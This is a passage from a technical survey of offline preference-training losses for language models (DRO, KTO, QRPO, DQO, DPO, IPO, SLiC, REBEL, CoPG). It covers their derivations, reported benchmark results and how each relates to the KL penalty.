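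L(π) = ½ · E[Var(r(x,y) − βℓ(x,y))],

where the variance is over the responses that μ gives to one prompt. Two responses are enough to estimate it. The loss then compares the difference between two ratings with the difference between two log-ratios, and V drops out. Recording only which response won, in place of the difference between ratings, turns this into IPO, one of the losses for preference pairs in the next section. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical comparison of regression on single rewards and on reward differences, treats terms that depend only on the prompt as a nuisance in this sense, since they have no effect on the optimal policy.

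Variance can't be estimated from one response per prompt, so DRO-P uses the variance across a batch of different prompts. This amounts to using one value for the whole batch, so a response can look good only because its prompt tends to receive high rewards. Suppose one prompt has rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for its three responses and another has 5, 6 and 5. The correct values at β = 1 are 0.416 and 5.416. With a shared value of about 2.9, every response to the second prompt looks better than expected and every response to the first looks worse. Training then raises the probability of the second prompt's poor responses and lowers the probability of the first prompt's good response.

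Richemond and colleagues report that DRO-P can still beat the model it started from but is less competitive than DRO-V, and they give no win rates for DRO-P. The pseudocode for DRO-P also differs from its loss in two ways. Differentiating the loss and dividing by β gives an expression with each rating minus the batch average and a factor of β/2 on the variance of the log-ratios, whereas the pseudocode has the raw rating and a factor of β. Using raw ratings makes little difference when they average zero, as they did in these experiments, but the larger factor doubles the penalty.

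### KTO and a shared reference point

A better-known method for single ratings, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also uses one number for a whole batch. It is based on prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and are less sensitive to changes further from that point.

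Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. With equal weights on the two kinds, its losses are

1 − σ(β(ℓ − z₀)) for a desirable response and 1 − σ(β(z₀ − ℓ)) for an undesirable one.

The reference point z₀ is meant to be the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy. Measuring this properly would require new samples from the current policy, so KTO uses an estimate instead. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They avoid the matched pairs because people often chose those responses as clear examples of good or bad answers, which gives them unusually large log-ratios.

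Unlike DRO, KTO doesn't give each response a target. The loss for a desirable response keeps falling as its probability rises, but the gradient shrinks because the logistic function flattens out. When β(ℓ − z₀) is 5 or −5, the function's slope is less than 3% of its maximum. The gradient also shrinks for desirable responses to which the policy assigns very low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this can protect the model from mislabelled ratings, but can also stop it from learning the hardest examples.

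One KTO ablation tests the runaway loss from the previous section. It replaces the logistic function with a straight line, so the training objective is linear in ℓ and has no limit. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 with ordinary KTO to 6.1, below the starting model's 46.3. But scores on the other three benchmarks stayed close to or slightly above the starting model's.

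Removing the reference point had a smaller effect, lowering the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 53.5 to 49.5 and the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 49.0. The GSM8K score was still well above the 40.0 achieved with DPO, the standard method for preference pairs. All these models started from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and were trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses.

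KTO has also been tested directly on the case that is hard for DRO in theory, where each prompt has only one response. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant conversation dataset and kept one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers over the dataset's own good responses in 63.1% of comparisons. The figure was 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO on pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the three results are hard to rank, but training on one response per prompt clearly didn't ruin the model. DRO's value network could memorise the ratings in this case, but KTO has no value network, so it can't fail in this way.

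### Testing DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on UltraFeedback, with the ratings rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. They used two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on instructions. To compare pairs of answers for helpfulness, they used PaLM 2, a Google language model. The main comparisons used five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

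The judge preferred DRO-V to KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. Against the 3-billion-parameter starting model, DRO-V won 81.5% of comparisons and KTO won 78.2%. The standard deviations, about one point, measure variation between sets of test prompts, not between repeated training runs.

The penalty strength made a substantial difference. For the smaller model, the win rates against the starting model were:

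| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The main comparison used the best β found for each method, 1 for DRO-V and 5 for KTO. Since 5 was the largest value tested, a larger β might have improved KTO's result further. Richemond and colleagues tuned only β for KTO, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate affects KTO more than any other setting. KTO also had less information, because Richemond and colleagues had to convert UltraFeedback's graded ratings into the binary labels it needs. They labelled a response desirable if its rating was above the batch average, so a mediocre response to a generously rated prompt could count as desirable.

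DRO-V was fairly insensitive to its learning rates. Increasing only the value network's rate fiftyfold raised the win rate against the starting model from 76.8% to 79.1%. There is no sign that the faster value network memorised the ratings, which would have left the policy with nothing to learn. However, several triplets in this dataset could share a prompt, and memorisation is much harder when one prompt has several different ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with one response per prompt.

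An ablation tested two design choices on the smaller model after 10,000 training steps, a quarter of the usual number. The figures are win rates against the starting model:

| | One value for the whole batch | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy and value networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Sharing a network between policy and value lowered performance by 14 to 21 points. With two networks, using separate values added 4.5 points, and that version won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single-value version. This gives some support to the main theoretical argument for DRO over KTO, that V should depend on the prompt, but the effect is modest. Even the single-value version, after a quarter of the training, did better against the starting model than KTO did at its best β. Some of DRO-V's advantage over KTO therefore probably comes from other differences,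 such as its squared loss or its use of graded ratings.

These results come from one dataset and one automated judge, and both models are small by current standards. The lead over KTO was narrower for the larger model. The experiments also did not compare DRO-V with DPO, although the pairs DPO needs would have been easy to build from prompts with several rated responses. Because UltraFeedback is a research dataset, the experiments do not show how DRO-V performs on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the feedback it was developed to use.

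### Making the value computable

Another approach is to change the reward so that V*(x) is known in advance. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, first show that sampled estimates of V*(x) become unreliable at small β, because a few rare high-reward responses dominate the average. They calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1.

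Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile: the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that beats 80% of them has a reward of 0.8, whether the original scores ran from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of exp(r/β) is then an easy integral, and for every prompt

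Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

QRPO puts β log Z in place of V(x) in the squared loss, so there is no value network to train and no risk of memorising ratings. At β = 0.1, this constant is about 0.77, so a response must beat about 77% of the reference model's responses before training makes it more likely. The target probability is ten times the reference probability for the best response and about 7% of it for a median response.

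To estimate the quantiles, the developer must also sample the reference model on each prompt and score the samples with a reward model or an automatic test. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt, all generated before training began. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes isn't enough, because nobody voted on the new samples. Using quantiles also changes the objective, because a quantile measures how a response ranks but not how much better it is. Matrenok and colleagues describe the resulting optimal policy as roughly equivalent to drawing 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best one, which at β = 0.1 means the best of 11.

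They compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs. These were DPO, SimPO (a preference loss that adjusts for response length) and REBEL (regression on the difference between two rewards). Each method had 225 training runs across different models, datasets and settings. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, after a correction for response length:

| Model and dataset | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
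|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

QRPO was ahead on Llama and performed about as well as SimPO on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, QRPO raised the average from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%.

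The Magpie-Air models used one reference sample per prompt, so the estimated quantile was 1 if the recorded response scored at least as high as the sample and 0 otherwise. QRPO's reward was effectively a comparison with one reference response, so the good scores there don't show the benefit of finely graded rewards. More samples did help when the training responses came from the reference model. When they came from a stronger model, as in Magpie-Air, nearly all of them ranked near the top, and extra samples added little.

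Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparison because it trains two networks together, which they think loses the simplicity of methods like DPO, and because it had no open implementation. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025), which proposes another method for unpaired feedback, compared it with KTO and DPO, but not DRO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### A value for each unfinished response

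DRO gives a whole response one rating and one value, which is a blunt signal for a long calculation with one wrong step. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, treat each token as a separate action instead. Their method, DQO, trains a value network that can evaluate any unfinished response. If s is the text so far and s′ is the text after one more token, the policy and the value network should satisfy

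V(s) + β · (log-ratio of the token) = reward for the token + V(s′).

Adding these equations over a complete response cancels all the intermediate values and leaves DRO's equation for the whole response. DRO is the special case of DQO in which a response consists of a single action.

In one example, a model made an algebra mistake partway through a problem about baseball cards. The estimated value dropped from 0.67 just before the mistake to 0.10 just after it, although the response had only a final score. The estimate wasn't reliable throughout, since it later rose to 0.47 while the reasoning was still wrong.

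Learning each value from the next estimated value can spread errors from one estimate to another, a risk Levine and colleagues described for robots. Ji and colleagues can reduce this risk by using the rewards that followed in the recorded response instead of the next estimate. They got their best results by relying entirely on the recorded rewards. Giving the estimates even a small weight cut the GSM8K score from 64.5% to 60.2%. They also multiply each response's loss by an importance weight, capped at about 2.7 to limit noise. Removing these weights from the policy's loss lowered the GSM8K score by at least 3.8 points.

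These experiments also tested DRO on larger models than the original ones. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma, with 7 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they had first fine-tuned on long worked solutions. They sampled 20 responses to each maths problem and marked each one right or wrong automatically. The baselines included rejection sampling, which simply imitates the correct responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always chose its most likely next token, except on AIME, a harder competition, where the score is an average over 30 sampled responses:

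| Method | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 14.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.6 | 21.7 | 82.0 | 71.4 | 23.1 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 18.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 15.6 |
| DPO | 63.5 | 23.2 | 82.0 | 68.2 | 17.4 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 66.9 | 17.0 |
| DQO | 64.5 | 24.9 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 25.3 |

DRO beat KTO on every test. This agrees with the original result, though the task was different and the models were more than twice as large. DRO was roughly level with DPO. On Qwen, imitating the correct responses worked better than either DRO or DPO, by about 6 points on AIME. Treating a response of up to several thousand tokens as a single action may have hurt DRO there, since DQO, which also learns from wrong answers, did better than imitation.

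The setting favoured DRO's value network, V. Twenty marked responses to a problem give a good estimate of how often the model solves it, so V was trained on far more data for each problem than a log with one vote per prompt would provide. When the twenty include both right and wrong answers, they also provide preference pairs, and a loss on those pairs can eliminate V.

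## Losses for preference pairs: DPO, IPO and their relatives

With two responses to the same prompt, there is no need to learn V(x) at all. Call the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l. The reward equation holds for each:

r(x,y_w) = V(x) + β · ℓ(x,y_w)

r(x,y_l) = V(x) + β · ℓ(x,y_l)

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

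r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β · Δ, where Δ = ℓ(x,y_w) − ℓ(x,y_l).

The gap Δ measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. If Δ = 1, the odds of y_w against y_l are e ≈ 2.7 times what they were under the reference. In the three-response example at β = 1, the best policy has log-ratios of 0.584 for B and −0.416 for A, which differ by 1, the same as the difference between their rewards.

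A preference dataset records only which response won, not the reward difference on the left-hand side. The losses in this section differ mainly in how they use that record to constrain Δ.

### From the Bradley-Terry model to DPO

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater picks y_w is σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Replacing the reward difference with β · Δ gives σ(βΔ), which depends only on the policy and the reference. Maximum likelihood then means minimising the average of

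−log σ(βΔ) = log(1 + exp(−βΔ))

over the recorded pairs. This is the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues. It replaces two stages of training, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it, with one. The policy itself serves as the reward model, through its implicit reward.

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose B over A in 73% of comparisons. The average loss on comparisons of A and B is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.73, which means βΔ = 1. The same holds for B against C, while A and C win equally often against each other, so their gap is 0. These gaps and the requirement that probabilities sum to one give (0.396, 0.538, 0.066), the same policy that the exact formula gave from the true rewards.

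Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO's best policy is the same as the one found by fitting Bradley-Terry rewards and then solving the penalised objective exactly, even if the raters' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that the best-fitting rewards are finite, and the paper's main criticism of DPO concerns the case where they aren't.

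The update for one pair is

β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

The DPO gradient update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. Each pair is weighted by σ(−βΔ), the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the rejected response being the better one, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly or barely separates.

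### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the problem as classification. The policy predicts that y_w won if βΔ is positive. Counting wrong predictions would give no useful gradient, because the count doesn't change when Δ changes slightly. For the same reason, classifiers are usually trained by minimising a smoother function f that penalises errors. Every such function gives a preference loss, the average of f(z), where z = βΔ.

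The logistic function log(1 + exp(−z)) gives DPO, and the square (z − 1)² gives IPO. The hinge function max(0, 1 − z), familiar from support vector machines, gives SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration. (The original SLiC method also has a supervised learning term, which this form leaves out.) The table shows each loss and, in brackets, its slope:

| | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
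| DPO | 0.69 (−0.50) | 0.31 (−0.27) | 0.05 (−0.05) |
| IPO | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) | 4 (+4) |
| SLiC | 1 (−1) | 0 (−1 just below, 0 just above) | 0 (0) |

Training starts at z = 0, where all three losses have negative slopes and so push the pair apart. At z = 3, where the pair is well separated, DPO still pushes it apart, with about a tenth of its initial force. SLiC has stopped pushing, because its slope is zero once the gap exceeds 1. IPO pulls the two responses back together, twice as hard as it pushed them apart at the start.

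All three losses depend only on the gap, so a gap of 1 gives the same loss even if both responses have become less likely. The next section covers this problem.

When raters disagree, the best gap is a compromise between the two outcomes. For a pair considered on its own, the value of z that minimises the average loss is:

| Share of raters who prefer the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
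| 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 | 1 or more |

SLiC's target gap is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so it captures the direction of a preference but not its strength. IPO's gap grows linearly with the majority and never exceeds 1. DPO's gap follows the log-odds, which grow slowly near 50% and very quickly near 100%.

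Other functions from the classification literature give losses that had no counterpart in preference training. Tang and colleagues list three:

- The exponential loss exp(−z), used in the AdaBoost algorithm, penalises wrongly ordered pairs very heavily. At z = −3 its slope is about −20, compared with −0.95 for DPO, so a few mislabelled pairs could have a large effect.
- The Savage loss 1/(1 + exp(z))² never exceeds 1, and its slope at z = −3 is only about −0.09. It largely ignores pairs that the policy orders very differently from the rater, which makes it robust to bad labels. (Tang and colleagues group it with the convex losses, but a bounded function that slopes downwards everywhere can't be convex.)
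- The truncated square, max(0, 1 − z)², behaves like IPO below z = 1 and like SLiC above it.

The paper shows that, for any f in the family, the policy that minimises the loss is the one that maximises the penalised objective under the reward function that minimises the same loss. Choosing f therefore means choosing how to infer rewards from comparisons.

### What IPO maximises

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues arrived at IPO differently, by questioning the objective. They begin with a general one that contains no rewards. It takes a response y from the policy and a response y′ from the behaviour policy μ, and maximises

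E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the usual expected reward minus a constant, so the best policy is the usual one.

The log-odds are a strange thing to maximise, though. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to them, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.3%. They also have no upper limit. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward of a response is then its win rate against responses from μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. By the general solution, the best policy satisfies

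Δ = [win rate of y_w − win rate of y_l] / β.

Nobody knows the win rates, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a regression on single recorded outcomes has the same minimum. Each pair enters the regression twice. With the winner first, the target for the gap is 1/β, and with the loser first it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½ · [(Δ − 1/β)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

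The target here is 1/(2β), but it is 1/β in the f(βΔ) form, which the figures below use. The β in that form is therefore twice the weight on the KL penalty in IPO's own objective.

IPO's reward makes sense even when preferences are circular, because every response still has a win rate. One experiment tested this with four responses, the fourth of which beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the third and fourth 75% of the time. At a penalty strength of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate, which is exaggerated when converted to log-odds.

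That explanation is doubtful. If both responses in each pair come independently from μ, DPO's average loss is lowest when the implicit rewards correctly predict each response's win rate. A response with a higher win rate then always has a higher implicit reward, so DPO and IPO would rank the four responses in the same order, with the fourth on top, and would differ only in the size of the gaps. The reported result may have come from the sampled data or from incomplete training.

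### When one response always wins

The more serious objection to DPO concerns preferences on which everyone agrees. If raters always prefer y_w to y_l, the Bradley-Terry model can fit a probability of 1 only with an infinite reward difference. The DPO loss on this pair, log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), keeps falling as Δ grows and has no minimum. A larger β changes how quickly the loss falls, but the probability of the rejected response goes to zero for every β, because a finite penalty can't offset an infinite reward difference.

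Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that are equally likely under the reference. If the first always wins, DPO's best policy always gives the first response, however large β is. Under IPO, the first response has probability σ(1/β), which is 73% at β = 1 and 52.5% at β = 10, so β still controls the distance from the reference.

A small sample of raters can easily be unanimous, even though people rarely all agree. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters will all choose it about 51% of the time. With one rater per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous. If a response appears in only one such comparison and loses, DPO pushes its probability toward zero based on that single vote.

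In one test, the dataset contained one comparison for each pair of three responses, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put essentially all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. In another test, DPO drove the probability to zero for a response that had never won a comparison, again at every penalty strength. Both tests trained only small tables of probabilities, with no language model, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how much it matters in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the experiments are enough to prove IPO better suited to sampled preferences.

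In theory, the two-stage method has the same problem, since a reward model fitted to unanimous choices should also produce infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it usually doesn't because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the data. Because the rewards stay finite, the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO loses this accidental protection because it merges the two stages.

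### Three replies

One reply is to stop training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves acknowledge as a standard remedy. DPO's slope shrinks as the pair separates, so the gap grows more and more slowly. If plain gradient descent acted on Δ alone, raising z from 3 to 6 would take about 17 times as many steps as raising it from 0 to 3. Even well into training, a larger β still means a smaller gap at any given step. But with early stopping, the final distance from the reference depends on the number of steps as well as β. The slowdown is also weaker with Adam, the optimiser in the experiments above, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which offsets much of the shrinking slope.

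Label smoothing, a common technique in classification, gives the loss a minimum. It assumes that each recorded choice is wrong with some small probability ε, and the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ).

This loss is lowest at βΔ = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. The best gap is then 2.2/β, so β controls the size of the gap again. At z = 3 the slope is positive, so training narrows the gap, as it does with IPO. But the developer has to choose ε. If each pair has one label, every pair gets the same target, no matter how clear or close the choice was. IPO has the same limitation.

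Tang and colleagues make a third reply, that human preferences are "almost never deterministic", so the bad case seldom arises. This is true of people, but the dataset may record only one person's choice for each pair. The result then depends on whether the model generalises across similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar comparisons between a short answer and a long one, and the short answer won 80 of them. A model that treats all 100 alike will settle at z = log 4 ≈ 1.4. A model that memorises each comparison can widen every gap without limit in the recorded direction. DRO's value network also had to avoid memorising when each prompt had one rating, so removing V does not remove that danger.

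Tang and colleagues' experiments on language models suggest that the danger is often manageable. They trained summarisation models with each loss in the family, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, and evaluated them every 2,000 steps for 20,000 steps. All the losses reached similar peak performance, but at different penalty strengths. IPO and the truncated square peaked near β = 1, and most of the others, including DPO, near β = 10. This fits the table of best gaps. With an 80% majority, DPO's best gap is more than twice IPO's at the same β, so DPO needs a larger β to stay equally close to the reference.

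When PaLM 2 judged the summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, but the best β was between 0.1 and 1 for all of them. The choice of β seemed to matter more than the choice of loss. IPO's finite target is an advantage in principle, but these results don't show that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

### From DRO to IPO

A preference label does not record how much better one response is than the other. If the data contain rewards, a loss can use them while still cancelling V, and DRO leads directly to such a loss.

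As the previous section explained, fitting the best value for a given policy turns DRO's loss into half the variance of r − βℓ over the responses to one prompt. For any quantity, the variance equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws. With y₁ and y₂ drawn from the behaviour policy, the loss is therefore

L(π) = ¼ · E[(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β · (ℓ(x,y₁) − ℓ(x,y₂)))²].

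Richemond and colleagues print ½ in place of ¼, which doesn't affect the minimum. They also write the two responses as samples from π, although the variance is over responses from μ. An implementation that followed the printed formula would need fresh samples from the model being trained, so it would no longer be offline.

If we know only which response won, we can put the winner first and replace the reward difference with 1. The loss then becomes ¼ · E[(1 − βΔ)²], which is IPO up to a constant factor.

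Replacing the reward difference with a preference label discards information about how much better one response is. Suppose one pair of responses has ratings of 0.9 and 0.7, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. At β = 1, the reward-difference loss has target gaps of 0.2 and 0.8, while IPO has a target gap of 1 for both pairs. If two responses are equally good, the reward-difference target is 0, but a rater forced to choose will still pick a winner, so IPO's target is still 1. IPO recovers the difference in strength only by averaging over many raters or similar pairs.

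Real rewards, however, have a scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 10, so a β tuned for one reward model may be badly wrong for another.

### REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, reach the same squared loss from the equation for the best policy, but use it repeatedly. In round t, the method collects pairs of responses, scores them with a reward model, and trains the next policy to minimise the average of

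[β · (log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))) − (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))]²,

where π_t is the current policy. (The paper writes 1/η for β.) The penalty therefore measures divergence from the latest policy, and the original fine-tuned model is the reference only in the first round. One response in each pair normally comes from π_t. The other can come from π_t too or from a fixed dataset. Training for a single round on scored pairs from the starting model is offline training in the sense used here.

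The theory behind REBEL doesn't require the regression to be right for every possible response. If the average squared error on the training distribution is at most ε in every round, then after T rounds at least one of the policies falls short of any comparison policy π′ by no more than a constant times

√(1/T) + √(C · ε), with C = max π′(y|x)/μ(y|x).

Here μ is the source of the second response in each pair. The coverage C measures how much more often the comparison policy gives a response than the data source does. If the reference in the three-response example supplies the data, C is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 for a policy that always answers B. If the data source never produces B, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also assumes that the current policy generates the other response in each pair, so it doesn't carry over unchanged to fixed data.

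Gao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Iterative DPO, one of the baselines, trained on fresh samples as REBEL did, but it used only the sign of each reward difference. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, averaged over three training runs with standard deviations below 2 points:

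| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed preference dataset | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 |

REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points over iterative DPO suggests that the size of the reward difference carries useful information. But REBEL also replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, and training a version of IPO on the same samples would have separated the two effects.

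A second experiment is closer to offline training. Gao and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, and kept the best and worst according to a reward model. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate corrected for response length rose from 22.9% to 44.9% with DPO and to 48.3% with REBEL. Without the correction, DPO reached 41.6% and REBEL 41.8%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, DPO scored 34.0 and REBEL 34.5.

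Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage to the finer reward information, but the advantage appears mainly after one correction, so it is weak support for their explanation. In Matrenok and colleagues' comparison of offline methods, REBEL mostly did worse than DPO. The evidence for keeping the reward difference looks stronger with fresh samples than with fixed ones.

### Contrastive Policy Gradient

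Some rewards are computed automatically rather than derived from a rater's comparison of two responses, such as the share of tests a program passes or a score for how well a summary follows from its source text. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues designed CoPG for arbitrary rewards of this kind in *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (2024). They present it as a policy gradient method that can learn from another policy's samples without importance sampling if it uses the right baseline.

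The squared loss on reward differences shows what such a baseline can look like. Differentiating it and dropping a constant factor gives an update for y₁ of

[(r(x,y₁) − βℓ(x,y₁)) − (r(x,y₂) − βℓ(x,y₂))] · ∇log π(y₁|x),

and the same update with the roles reversed for y₂. This is a policy gradient in which each response's penalised reward has the other response's penalised reward as its baseline. An error in the level of the rewards for a prompt affects both responses equally and cancels, so it can't distort the final policy as a wrong V can.

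With β = 0 and two fresh samples from the current policy, the update reduces to REINFORCE leave-one-out, a standard online method that uses the rewards of the other samples as each sample's baseline. With β = 0 on fixed data, the loss would again have no minimum. Flet-Berliac and colleagues show that CoPG includes both IPO and the classic policy gradient as special cases.

The CoPG experiments used a toy bandit problem and a summarisation task in which a learned reward function was treated as the ground truth. This is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm optimises the reward it is given, but it excludes by design the errors in estimated rewards that make a penalty necessary on fixed data.

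## What an offline loss penalises and what it leaves free

KL averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so the weight of each response in that average changes as the policy trains. An offline loss can evaluate the log-ratio only on recorded responses, and each one keeps the same weight however likely the policy makes it.

DRO, DPO and IPO are all derived from the KL-penalised objective, but with too little data they may not limit the KL divergence. Training can reach the minimum of any of these losses while the KL divergence grows, because probability can move to responses that are not in the dataset.

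### When the squared log-ratio matches KL

Write ℓ for the log-ratio again. Training changes the KL divergence in two ways, by changing how often the policy gives each response and by changing the log-ratios themselves:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ℓ · ∇log π] + E[∇log π], with y drawn from π.

The second term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so some can rise only if others fall.

Now take half the squared log-ratio of a single response, ½ℓ². The reference is fixed, so ∇ℓ equals ∇log π, and the gradient of ½ℓ² is ℓ · ∇log π. Averaging this over responses from π gives exactly the KL gradient. Averaging it over responses from μ gives

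Σ_y μ(y|x) · ℓ(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x).

A response that μ never gives has no weight in this sum, even if the policy now gives it most of the time.

This is the squared penalty in DRO, and Richemond and colleagues note that it has the same gradient as KL only if the responses come from the current policy. When the reference model produced the data, that condition holds at the start of training, but every log-ratio is then zero, so there is nothing to penalise. The two gradients start to differ as the policy moves away from the reference model.

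Preference losses depend on the gap Δ between two log-ratios. When two responses are sampled independently from π, the gradient of ½Δ² averages to twice the KL gradient, because the terms that mix the two responses average to zero. Tang and colleagues state this result without the factor of two, an omission that changes only the gradient's scale.

### KL estimates with the wrong gradient

Sampling fresh responses from the policy doesn't guarantee the right penalty either. Training code usually estimates KL by averaging some function of ℓ over sampled responses. If the developer adds this estimate to the loss, the software differentiates it with the samples held fixed, and so misses the effect of training on how often each response appears. An estimate can then have the right value and the wrong gradient:

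| Function added to the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | KL | zero |
| ½ℓ² | close to KL near the reference | gradient of KL |
| exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | KL | gradient of the forward KL |

The plain log-ratio averages to KL by definition, but including it in the loss adds only noise to the gradient. The function in the last row also averages to KL, because exp(−ℓ) averages to 1. Its gradient is (1 − exp(−ℓ)) · ∇log π. Since exp(−ℓ) is π_ref/π, averaging over π gives −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). GRPO, a widely used online method, adds the last-row function to its loss.

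The difference is largest for responses the reference almost never gives. Suppose a model chooses between two responses and gives each half the time. If one has a reference probability of 0.1, the KL penalty pushes its score down with a gradient of 0.55, and the substitute penalty in the last row pushes it down with a gradient of 0.40. If the reference probability is one in a million, the KL gradient is 3.45 but the substitute's is only 0.50, because the substitute's gradient depends little on how rare the response is under the reference.

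A developer can get the right gradient by subtracting βℓ from each response's reward, since the policy-gradient update then contains ℓ · ∇log π. Here ℓ must be the log-ratio of the whole response. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately penalises a token for its own departure from the reference but not for the later departures it causes.

### How far recorded pairs control KL

While the policy is close to the reference, Tang and colleagues approximate the loss f(βΔ) on a recorded pair by

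f(0) + f′(0) · βΔ + ½f″(0) · β²Δ².

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the middle term widens the gap in the recorded direction. The last term regularises by penalising the squared gap. Its relative strength depends on f″(0)/|f′(0)|, which is 1 for IPO and ½ for DPO, so DPO initially behaves like IPO with half the β.

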